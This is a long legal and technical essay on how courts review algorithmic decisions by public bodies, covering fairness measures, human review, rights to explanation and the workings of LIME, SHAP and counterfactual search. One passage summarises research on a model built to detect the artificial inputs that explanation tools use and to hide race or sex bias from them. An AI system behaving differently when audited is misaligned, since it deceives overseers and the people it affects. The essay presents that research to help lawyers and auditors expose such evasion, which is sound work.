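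An office must tell the court which measure it chose to equalise and why, because it can usually find one on which its model looks fair. If the complaint is that blameless people are checked, the share of error-free households checked comes closest to measuring the harm. Precision matters more when officials treat a score as evidence against someone. Recall matters when selection brings help, such as a visit from a debt adviser, and the harm is being overlooked. The office should disclose all of these figures with the base rates, since it might otherwise choose its measure after seeing the results.

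The base rates should come from a random sample of each group, because records of past checks also reflect whom staff chose to check. Different base rates can explain only a limited gap in false alarm rates. With equal precision and recall, base rates of 12% and 8% produce false alarm rates that differ by a factor of 1.6. A gap as large as the one in the Police National Database test, where the rate for Black subjects was over 130 times the rate for white subjects, needs another explanation.

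### *Bridges*: the balance argument lost, the equality argument won

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that South Wales Police had caught him on camera twice. The first time was in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, when the software flagged ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests. The second was outside a defence exhibition in March 2018, when there was one correct match, no false alert and no arrest. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force lacked an adequate legal basis because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not then need to consider proportionality, but it did so because the parties had argued the point fully.

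Bridges disputed only the last step, fair balance, and lost. His lawyers argued that the judges should weigh the effect on everyone who passed the cameras. The court answered that his complaint concerned the effect of two deployments on him, which was negligible. It added at paragraph 143 that a slight impact does not become weightier because other people share it, as balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication".

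The argument holds for people whose data the software deleted within moments. It does not cover a hundred people whom officers wrongly stop, because each suffers more than negligible harm. The court had no such person before it. The judges also accepted at paragraph 140 that, in a challenge to a general policy, it may be right to weigh the impact on everyone affected. German constitutional law goes further and treats an interference as more serious when it reaches many people who gave no cause for it.

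The equality ground succeeded. The **public sector equality duty**, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires British public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges had to show that the force had not made reasonable enquiries, not that the software discriminated, and the force's own evidence helped him.

A police officer, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed the 290 alerts and seen no bias. He classed the people involved as white north European in 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones. The court pointed out that nobody knew the ethnicity or sex of the people who had walked past without an alert, because the software had deleted their data. This protected privacy but made it impossible to calculate false alert rates by group from the street data.

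Edgell's figures for men and women show how much the missing numbers matter. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, against 66% for men, although many of the false alerts for women involved two watchlist faces with very common features. But men set off more false alerts in total, 124 against 84 for women. If equal numbers of men and women walked past, a man was about one and a half times as likely as a woman to set off a false alert.

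The supplier's evidence did not fill the gap. A manager said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide mix of ethnicities, but the company kept the details secret. The court held that commercial confidentiality may be understandable but does not relieve an authority of its own duty. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the bodies that use their systems.

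Despite this secrecy, an authority can test the software from outside, using photographs of people whose identity, sex and ethnicity the testers know. It does not need the training data, and balanced training data would not prove equal error rates. After the judgment, the National Physical Laboratory (2023) ran such a test for the Met and South Wales Police.

The split in *Bridges* shows that audit evidence matters most where the law obliges the authority to obtain it. The authority breached the equality duty by not testing, but the missing test did not count against it at the fair balance step, because the judges were weighing one man's experience. Similarly, the prisoner in *Ewert* won on a statutory duty to check the tools and lost on the constitution. The Hague court, by contrast, weighed the unverified risk of discrimination as part of the fair balance when it ruled on SyRI. Maxwell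 and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask how courts should divide the burden of testing between the government and the person affected, and welcome the guidance in *Bridges*.

How a claimant frames a case can exclude such evidence. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's facial recognition policy, arguing that it left officers too much discretion. They did not contest its proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed their case and refused to admit expert reports on how widely the cameras reached and how well they worked, since neither question helped decide whether the policy was clear enough. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls the lack of an equality claim a missed opportunity and notes that Thompson intends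 to appeal.

### What would prove that a human check works

States often answer evidence of errors by saying that a person reviews every result. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* says that trained officers review each alert before anyone acts on it. The Home Office says the same of database matches, although it has also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In *Bridges*, the lower court had counted the operator's review in the force's favour as "an important failsafe". The Court of Appeal replied that people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify strangers, and that a review would not have shown the force whether its software was biased.

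At the fair balance step, a court should weigh a human check by how many errors it corrects. In the facial recognition example, suppose the operator dismisses 70 of the 100 false alerts and one of the eight correct ones. The check prevents 70 mistaken stops, but officers still stop 37 people, seven rightly and 30 by mistake.

The operator has overridden 71 of 108 alerts, an **override rate** of 66%. An operator who dismissed 71 alerts at random would have the same rate, but would leave in place two or three correct alerts and about 34 wrong ones. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because the model may usually be right or reviewers may approve whatever it produces. The rate is informative only once someone has established which overrides were correct, which includes checking a sample of the cases the reviewer dismissed.

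Time per case can rule out a serious review but cannot prove one. An official who closes 120 files in an eight-hour day spends an average of four minutes on each, which is too little to read a year of bank statements. The judge should also ask what reviewers see. An operator who compares the same two photographs as the software will often make the same mistake, such as confusing two brothers. A caseworker who phones the household has information that the model lacked. Staff also have a reason to pursue a flagged file if they must give written reasons for dropping it but not for pursuing it.

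The best evidence is a comparison of **accuracy with and without the score**. The office takes files whose correct outcome it knows, hides the score from some officials and shows it to others. An invented test with 400 files might come out like this:

| | Correct where the score is right (300 files) | Correct where the score is wrong (100 files) | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score alone | 300 | 0 | 75% |
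| Officials without the score | 220 | 60 | 70% |
| Officials with the score | 270 | 26 | 74% |

The office could report that the score raised its officials' accuracy from 70% to 74%. But officials using the score are slightly less accurate than the score alone, and they catch only 26 of the score's 100 mistakes. Without the score, they would have got 60 of those 100 files right. If the state relies on human review as a safeguard, the relevant figures are in the middle column.

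**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. Green warned that a nominal human check can make a faulty system look acceptable, and proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

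The effect does not always appear. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants did not do this, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them more careful.

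*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides the most direct evidence on states' claims about human oversight. In the study, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received AI recommendations on hiring or lending. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

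Showing reviewers an explanation does not reliably help. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer logic questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze puzzles when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the puzzle unaided.

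This difference suggests that caseworkers should get explanations they can check. "The score is high because the register shows a second income in March" points to a payslip that somebody can look up, whereas a chart of how 50 variables contributed gives the caseworker nothing to verify and may look authoritative. Most of these experiments used short tasks rather than real files, so an office still has to test its own staff on its own cases.

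### Scores that decide and officials who sign

The legal protections that apply also depend on whether a human really decides. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and passes it to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions and that it only supplied a number.

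The EU Court of Justice rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains that the court relied on the finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's final act counted, the agency could escape Article 22 by presenting its score as mere preparation, and the borrower would lose protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern about this gap in protection.

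The judgment lets a party measure human involvement by the share of people with a bad score whom officials nevertheless treated favourably. "Almost all" described the facts of the case and did not set a threshold, so the law remains unclear for an office that departs from the score in, say, one case in five. The office might also argue that being selected for a check does not affect a person significantly enough. That defence could matter wherever high-scoring files go to an investigator, as in the French family-benefits system, and it is weaker when the check is a home visit than when it is a letter.

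Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required authorities that take significant decisions solely by automated means to inform the person, hear their side, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) proposes filling this gap with an older rule of English common law.

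The rule comes from *Tameside* (1976), in which a minister ordered a newly elected council to carry out a school reform it had abandoned. The minister doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time, but had not found out whether it could manage without the teachers who refused to cooperate. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Under this **duty to inquire**, Huq argues, an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation must look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how, and how heavily, the official relies on the recommendation.

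The duty is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because later case law mostly lets the authority decide what to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once officials depend on a system, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

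The equality duty is stricter because it requires an authority to obtain relevant information it lacks. A claimant who suspects that a tool works worse for one sex or ethnic group should therefore rely on that duty first. *Tameside* is more useful when a tool may be unreliable for everyone. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) raises both concerns about tools that assist asylum caseworkers, finding no adequate assessment of how they affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate.

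## Giving the affected person reasons that can be contested

An official who reviews a score usually works from the same records as the model. The person concerned may know that the records are wrong, for instance because a lodger still listed on the population register moved out months ago. But this knowledge helps only if the office explains which records led to its decision.

Courts consider whether people can contest decisions when they review a whole system, because the harm an error does depends partly on how long it lasts. If two offices each wrongly stop 1,000 payments a year, and one corrects 800 within a fortnight while the other corrects none, the second does far more harm even though their models have the same error rate. The Hague court counted it against SyRI that people with a risk report could hardly defend themselves.

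Objections also reveal errors. *K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a program that set care budgets for disabled adults in Idaho. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) records that when people could ask for a human review of their budget, 62% of the reviewed budgets went up. People with good grounds are more likely to ask for a review, so the program's overall error rate was probably lower. State officials put it at 10% to 15%, but the state had never checked how many people received too little, and it had abolished the review.

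### What *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires

The EU Court of Justice set the current European standard on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference agency, had automatically rated her credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the refusal was hard to understand because her credit score was good.

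An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this ruling then asked what the agency must do in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the answer, which is that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

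The words "actually applied" rule out a general account of how credit scoring works, as well as a plausible story that does not match the calculation. A list of the data is not enough, because the customer must learn what the agency did with them. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a formula, a bare algorithm or a description of every step is not sufficient.

The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it gives the person something to check or act on. It may not be enough on its own, because "With €200 more income we would have accepted you" leaves out what other data the agency used, some of which could be wrong. If the agency objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or someone else's data, a supervisory authority or court decides how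 much the person may see.

### AERIUS: the assumptions behind a public calculator

The Dutch Council of State (Raad van State) had already demanded a different kind of disclosure in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), which concerned permits for farms whose nitrogen emissions settle on protected nature areas. The authorities relied on a national nitrogen programme and on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project deposits and how much room remains for new projects.

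Anyone could use the AERIUS calculator on a public website, which also offered 190 factsheets on its data and methods, but the court still found gaps in what the state had disclosed. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten of them. For example, the state had not published the calculations behind its exemption for projects that deposit less than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare a year. It had also not explained how it arrived at the share of farms it expected to close, or how it took into account that ammonia levels in the air had stopped falling. Without this information, an objector could run the calculator but could not tell whether its assumptions were sound.

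The court held that the ministers had to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and on their own initiative. Objectors must be able to examine this material, or have an expert do so, and dispute it with reasons. Benhadi traces the rule to earlier cases about noise. In one, a minister argued that an expert could have made an appointment to see the data behind a noise study for a ring road. The court replied that the minister should have attached the data to the study or put them online or, if neither was possible, at least stated in the study where people could inspect them.

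The ministers had to repair the gaps, but the Raad van State (2017) let them decide whether to start before the EU Court of Justice had answered separate questions about nature protection law. The programme eventually failed because of those questions. The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201701683/6/R3* (2019), a decision on a motorway, repeats the court's conclusion that the authorities could not base permits on the programme's environmental assessment.

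### Italy: opacity as a defect in itself

Italy's Council of State, the Consiglio di Stato, considered an algorithm that the state had disclosed almost nothing about. The education ministry used it in 2015 to assign permanent posts to teachers, and gave no reasons for the results. Some teachers who had asked for upper secondary schools got posts in lower secondary schools in distant provinces, teaching subjects they had never taught. Colleagues ranked below them later received posts near home.

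In *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), the Consiglio di Stato welcomed automation for mass procedures such as assigning teachers to posts, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that must satisfy the usual principles, including proportionality. People must be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, which priorities it applies and which data it uses. The authority must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. Judges must be able to review everything from the data entry to whether the rule is reasonable. The court ruled for the teachers and confirmed them in the local posts that the ministry had found for them after an interim order to reconsider their cases.

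In a later case about transfers, the ministry argued that the algorithm merely put its instructions into mathematical form. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) rejects this, because an authority must prove that its program matches the law, at least by showing its instructions and how the program worked. The teachers in the first case had also proved specific breaches of the law, but this time the procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts. The judges dismissed the ministry's appeal and gave no weight to the supplier's confidentiality, since a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

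These principles may not apply to every algorithm the Italian state uses. Marongiu's *Italian Latium Regional Administrative Tribunal, Decision no. 8384, 16 may 2023* describes a ruling that treated software for placing substitute teachers as a private-law act of the state as employer, so disputes about it go to the ordinary courts.

### Houston: scores that nobody could recalculate

The Houston teachers wanted to check the calculation as well as understand it. Their school district paid the software company SAS to compare the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. The district then aimed to get rid of at least 85% of the teachers rated ineffective on these scores.

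Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report, and a list of their pupils with the share of teaching credited to the teacher. They did not get the equations, the source code, the decision rules or the full test data. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the teachers' expert failed to reproduce the scores despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. The district did not have the code and never verified the scores itself.

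A tiny mistake could change a teacher's category, because a teacher with a score of −2.01 fell into the lowest one and a teacher with −1.99 did not. The district also warned that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. The judge concluded that no teacher could verify a score without the data behind all the other scores.

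The court allowed the due process claim to proceed. It added that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The case settled without a trial. The teachers' union AFT reports in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district agreed not to dismiss any teacher based on these scores as long as the teacher cannot independently test or challenge them.

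An explanation that met the 2025 European standard might not have been enough for these teachers. It could have shown that the district had credited a teacher with the wrong pupils, but not that the code contained an error. To verify a score, the affected person or their expert needs the inputs and a way to rerun the calculation.

### Idaho: every figure and still no reason

Idaho's Medicaid programme, part of the American public health insurance system for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live at home. An assessor records each person's needs, and a computer program turns the answers into an annual budget. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and continued through the other entries.

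*K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, reports that the state first called its formula a trade secret. Later notices attached the whole calculation but did not explain why a budget was lower than the year before. *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes Judge Lynn Winmill's objection that a notice explained only that "several factors may have affected" the budget. The notice did not identify which factors had actually changed the budget.

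In 2016 the judge rejected a third version of the notice because it let an assessor tick a box confirming that they had "observed or verified" a change without saying how. If the assessor had relied on someone else's remark, the participant would never learn of it and could not dispute it. The judge proposed separate boxes, with a required explanation whenever the assessor had verified a change by means other than observing it.

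Participants could also not copy the scored assessment booklet or use it at a hearing, though they could look at it, because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright and keep people from preparing for the test. Yet a few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho gave the state 90 days to submit four plans. The state had to let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and present them on appeal, and it had to define "health and safety", the standard officials used to decide appeals. It also had to improve the program and test it regularly, and ensure that everyone had a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. A clearer notice would have done little for those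 clients without someone to help them use it.

Idaho then repeated its mistake by choosing a new assessment whose publisher refused to release the manual. A judge found that withholding the manual from participants throughout the process "defies logic", as ACLU of Idaho reports, and the publisher stopped working with the state. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) holds the state in contempt, partly because it missed a June 2022 deadline for a new budget program. In September 2025 the state was still choosing an assessment, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). A public body should secure the right to disclose such material before it signs a contract.

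### Which rights apply now

The right to an explanation in Europe depends partly on how much an official contributed to the decision.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | EU AI Act, Article 86 | UK GDPR, Article 22C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision covered | Automated decision within Article 22 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system, even if an official takes it | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
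| What the person gets | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied | On request, the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it |
| Status | In force | Applies from 2 August 2026 under the 2024 text | In force since 5 February 2026 |

Article 86 fills a gap because an authority cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision. But it covers only decisions that have legal or similar effects on the person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

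An authority could dispute the date in the table. The European Commission's proposed postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the high-risk chapter contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the authority could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. Anyone who relies on Article 86 should check the amended text and when the authority began using the system, because older systems have a later deadline.

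Article 22C does not specify how detailed the information must be. The UK GDPR has its own version of Article 15, so a claimant in Britain can also ask for the logic of an automated decision. British courts may consider the 2025 EU judgment but do not have to follow it.

### One decision, two explanations

Suppose the benefits office lets its program suspend a housing allowance whenever a household reaches 70 points. No official looks at the case first, and the household loses money at once, so the right in Article 15 should apply. The office might send this letter:

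> We have suspended your housing allowance from 1 October after an automated risk assessment. Our model uses 50 variables from four official registers. Factors that may affect the result include income, household composition and housing history. The model calculates the score as 25 + Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is the value of a variable and *wᵢ* its weight. Your score is 74, and the limit is 70. You may object within six weeks.

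Every sentence could be true, and the letter would still fail. The household learns which factors might have mattered, as in Idaho, but not which ones did. The formula does not help, because the letter omits the values and weights, and a table of all 50 would be neither concise nor easy to understand. A better letter would be only slightly longer:

> We have suspended your housing allowance of €410 a month from 1 October. A computer program made this decision and no member of staff has reviewed it. The program adds up points for facts in official registers and suspends payment at 70 points. You have 74. Every household starts with 25. You received 28 because the population register lists a second adult, J. Berg, at your address since 3 March, and your application names nobody else. You received 18 because the tax register shows wages of €1,150 for June and you declared €900. Your move last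 year added 3. Nothing else changed your score. Without the second adult you would have 46 points, and with matching wages 56. In either case we would have kept paying. Without the move you would have 71, and we would still have suspended payment. If either register is wrong, you have until 12 November to send us a tenancy agreement, a payslip or other evidence. A caseworker will review your case and can restore the payment whatever the score. You can also ask us for a copy of the data and help with your objection.

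This letter very probably meets the standard. It identifies the data, explains their effect and shows which changes would have reversed the decision. The last paragraph goes beyond explaining the logic, but without it the household might not know how to respond. The office may hesitate to name J. Berg, whose data are also protected, but the household can hardly dispute the entry without knowing whom it concerns.

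The figures are easy to produce here because the program only adds up points. For a more complicated model, the office would need a separate method to estimate the effect of each input. That method can be wrong, and a letter with invented contributions would look just as convincing as an accurate one.

### What an individual objection cannot reach

If J. Berg moved out in June, the household can send proof and get its money back. But if the register is right, the household has little to contest, even though the system may be unjustified. The letter does not show why a second adult adds 28 points, how often households with 74 points have received too much, or whether a letter asking about the lodger would have worked as well as a suspension. The necessity step depends on that last comparison, which an explanation of a single decision cannot provide.

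In the Houston case, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas made the same distinction. The judge used "accuracy" to mean that SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method, and treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate matter. The teachers could pursue their complaint about calculation but lost on whether the scores measured good teaching, because American law requires only a rational link between a measure and its aim. The court accepted that governments may use "blunt tools" with marginal results. Under proportionality review the school district would have faced a stricter test, but the teachers would still have needed evidence about the whole system and its alternatives.

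The Idaho participants got such evidence by suing as a group. They learned that the state had started with 3,512 records but built its program from only 733, and that it had not recalculated the program every year, though it knew it should. No individual notice would have contained these facts. The judge ordered the state to pay $400,234 for the lawyers' work up to that point, far more than most individuals could risk over a single budget. The Dutch rule on AERIUS lowers that cost by requiring the authority to publish its assumptions before anyone sues.

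Individual objections can still provide evidence about the system if the office records which fact each person disputed and what the caseworker found. If 300 of 400 objections about a second adult succeed, the population register is poor evidence of who lives where, and the office should reconsider the 28 points. But this record omits people who never object and households that receive too much without being flagged, so the office still needs to check a random sample.

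## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The points in the letter about J. Berg are exact, but for a more complicated model the office would have to estimate what each fact contributed. Anyone who relies on such estimates in court has to show that they are faithful, meaning that they describe what the model computes.

### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search work

All three methods run the model on altered versions of a person's file and compare the results.

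**LIME** builds a simple copy of the model that is meant to hold only near one case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the steps. The software creates many variants of the file by adding random noise to its values, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum *g* to the results by making this quantity as small as possible:

Σ *π*(*x′*) [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² + *Ω*(*g*)

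Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the variant *x′*, *π*(*x′*) is larger for variants that resemble the original file, and *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty that keeps the number of variables small. The weights in *g* are the explanation, and they depend on how widely the variants spread. If a score jumps at an income of €1,500 and a household earns €1,300, income will get almost no weight when the software varies it by about €50, but considerable weight when the variation is €500.

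**SHAP** divides the difference between a person's score and a baseline score among the variables. The baseline is a reference file, or the average over a set of files. The software starts from the baseline, switches one variable after another to the person's own value, and records how much the score changes at each switch. Because the order of the switches can matter, SHAP averages over all possible orders. With *n* variables, the contribution of variable *i* is its Shapley value:

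*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of variables that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of variables in it. *v*(*S*) is the score when the variables in *S* have the person's values and all others have baseline values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in *S* come before *i*. Fifty variables form more than a quadrillion groups, so the software usually uses a sample of them. For models made of decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly.

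**Counterfactual search** looks for the smallest change to a file that would change the decision. This requires a measure of distance, so somebody has to decide whether €200 of income is a bigger change than a year of age. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) searched a German credit data set with 20 variables and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

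### Ten points and four baselines

Suppose a model adds 10 points to a score only if an applicant was born abroad and has also moved in the past year. This applicant meets both conditions, and the baseline applicant meets neither. SHAP switches the baseline's values to the applicant's one at a time, in both possible orders. If birthplace is switched first, the score doesn't change until the recent move is switched too, so the move gets all 10 points. In the other order, birthplace gets all 10. SHAP averages the two results, which gives each condition 5 points.

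With a baseline applicant who was also born abroad but has not moved, switching the birthplace changes nothing in either order, so the move gets all 10 points.

| Baseline | Born abroad | Recent move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Born in the country, has not moved | 5 | 5 |
| Born abroad, has not moved | 0 | 10 |
| Born in the country, has moved | 10 | 0 |
| All applicants (20% born abroad, 10% moved, independently) | 4.4 | 5.4 |

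An office accused of discrimination could present the second row and truthfully say that its software attributed no points to birthplace. The claimant's expert could present the third row, which is equally correct. SHAP guarantees that the contributions in every row add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, so a correct total is not evidence that the baseline was well chosen.

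Counterfactual search leaves the office a similar choice. Changing either fact removes the 10 points, and an office allowed to choose which counterfactual to report will probably mention the move.

Each row answers a different question. The second explains why this applicant scored higher than other people born abroad, which does not help a court decide whether birthplace matters. The parties should therefore agree on the comparison before anyone runs the software. The law can also narrow the choice. American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons, and the official commentary gives two examples of groups to compare them with, applicants who only just passed and all applicants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that compares the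 applicant with an approved reference profile.

When variables are correlated, an analyst must also choose which version of SHAP to use. Suppose postcode and nationality always go together in the data, and the model adds 10 points for the postcode but gives nationality a weight of zero. Interventional SHAP replaces each variable separately, and attributes 10 points to the postcode and none to nationality. Conditional SHAP uses the fact that knowing one variable reveals the other, and attributes 5 points to each. The interventional version describes the calculation, while the conditional version can expose a proxy but also assigns points to a variable the model ignores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that a contribution is underdetermined if the report does not state such choices.

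### A biased model with harmless explanations

A developer can also build a model so that explanation software gives a false account of it. Explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial files, which often look unlike real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a program to recognise artificial files and used it to switch the model between two rules. The model decided by race or sex alone for real people and used a harmless variable for artificial files.

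The researchers tried this on records of 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. With one harmless variable in the disguise, LIME ranked that variable first for every test case in the first two data sets and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool, but the disguise still moved race or sex out of first place for all the communities, 84% of the defendants and 85% of the loan applicants. With two harmless variables, it succeeded for 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. The models disguised against SHAP also gave the same answer as the original biased models in only 75% to 91% of cases.

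A benefits office is unlikely to commit this kind of fraud, but the weakness matters even without fraud. An artificial file may describe a 19-year-old with 30 years of pension contributions. The training data included no such person, so the model's score for that file is more or less accidental, but the explanation is still partly based on it.

The disguise hides bias only from software that relies on artificial files. On real files, the model disguised to fool LIME still decided entirely by race or sex, so counting results by group would have exposed the bias. An expert can also change one fact at a time in real files. Lighthouse Reports did something close to this in Rotterdam when it changed only the language variables in the city's data.

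### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four data sets and eight models. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records with only seven variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite order for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which have more variables, and at least as much on neural networks as on a simple weighted sum. On news texts, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the most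 important words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images divided into large regions.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement between SHAP and another method, they chose SHAP 67% of the time. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory behind it, was newer, or gave a result that matched their intuition. The paper's summary reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution. That figure comes from only 14 people, but it still gives counsel reason to ask in cross-examination why the expert chose this method and whether they chose it before seeing the result.

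Sarpong and Commey point out that many explanation methods measure different things, so their results should be expected to differ, and a difference is not always a fault. Before counting a difference as real disagreement, they would check that both methods explain the same output with the same variables, then compare the baselines, then rule out sampling error.

Agreement between explanation methods is also limited evidence that they match the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between methods as something a developer can adjust in training, so an office could obtain a model on which two methods agree without showing that either is right.

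Bordt and colleagues think these problems make such explanations unsuitable for disputes between opponents. A developer trying to understand a model wants the most informative explanation, but an office facing a lawsuit has an incentive to look for one that nobody can contest. The office can choose the method, its settings and the reference data. It can also choose the model, because models that make nearly the same predictions can have different explanations. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

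They add that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision that a judge could check the explanation against. They advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the office's explanations and test the model directly. This is right for most of what a court has to decide, particularly whether a model treats groups differently. But calling explanations useless once an examiner has access goes too far. With 50 variables there are 1,225 pairs to test, and an attribution can suggest where to start. The person concerned also has a right to reasons, whatever an examiner finds. Somebody can at least check a counterfactual such as "without the second adult, you would have 46 points" by running the model once.

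### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that it is unsafe to infer from an input's contribution whether changing that input would have changed the score. People often make this inference. If income contributed nothing, they assume that a different income would have left the score the same.

For example, suppose a score depends only on monthly income. It is 20 at €1,000, rises steadily to 40 at €1,500 and falls steadily back to 20 at €2,000. For a household earning €2,000, with a baseline of €1,000, SHAP attributes 0 points to income because both scores are 20. But if the household earned €100 less, its score would be 4 points higher. The attribution compares the household with a distant baseline, so it doesn't show how the score changes close to the household's own income, which is what the household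 wants to know.

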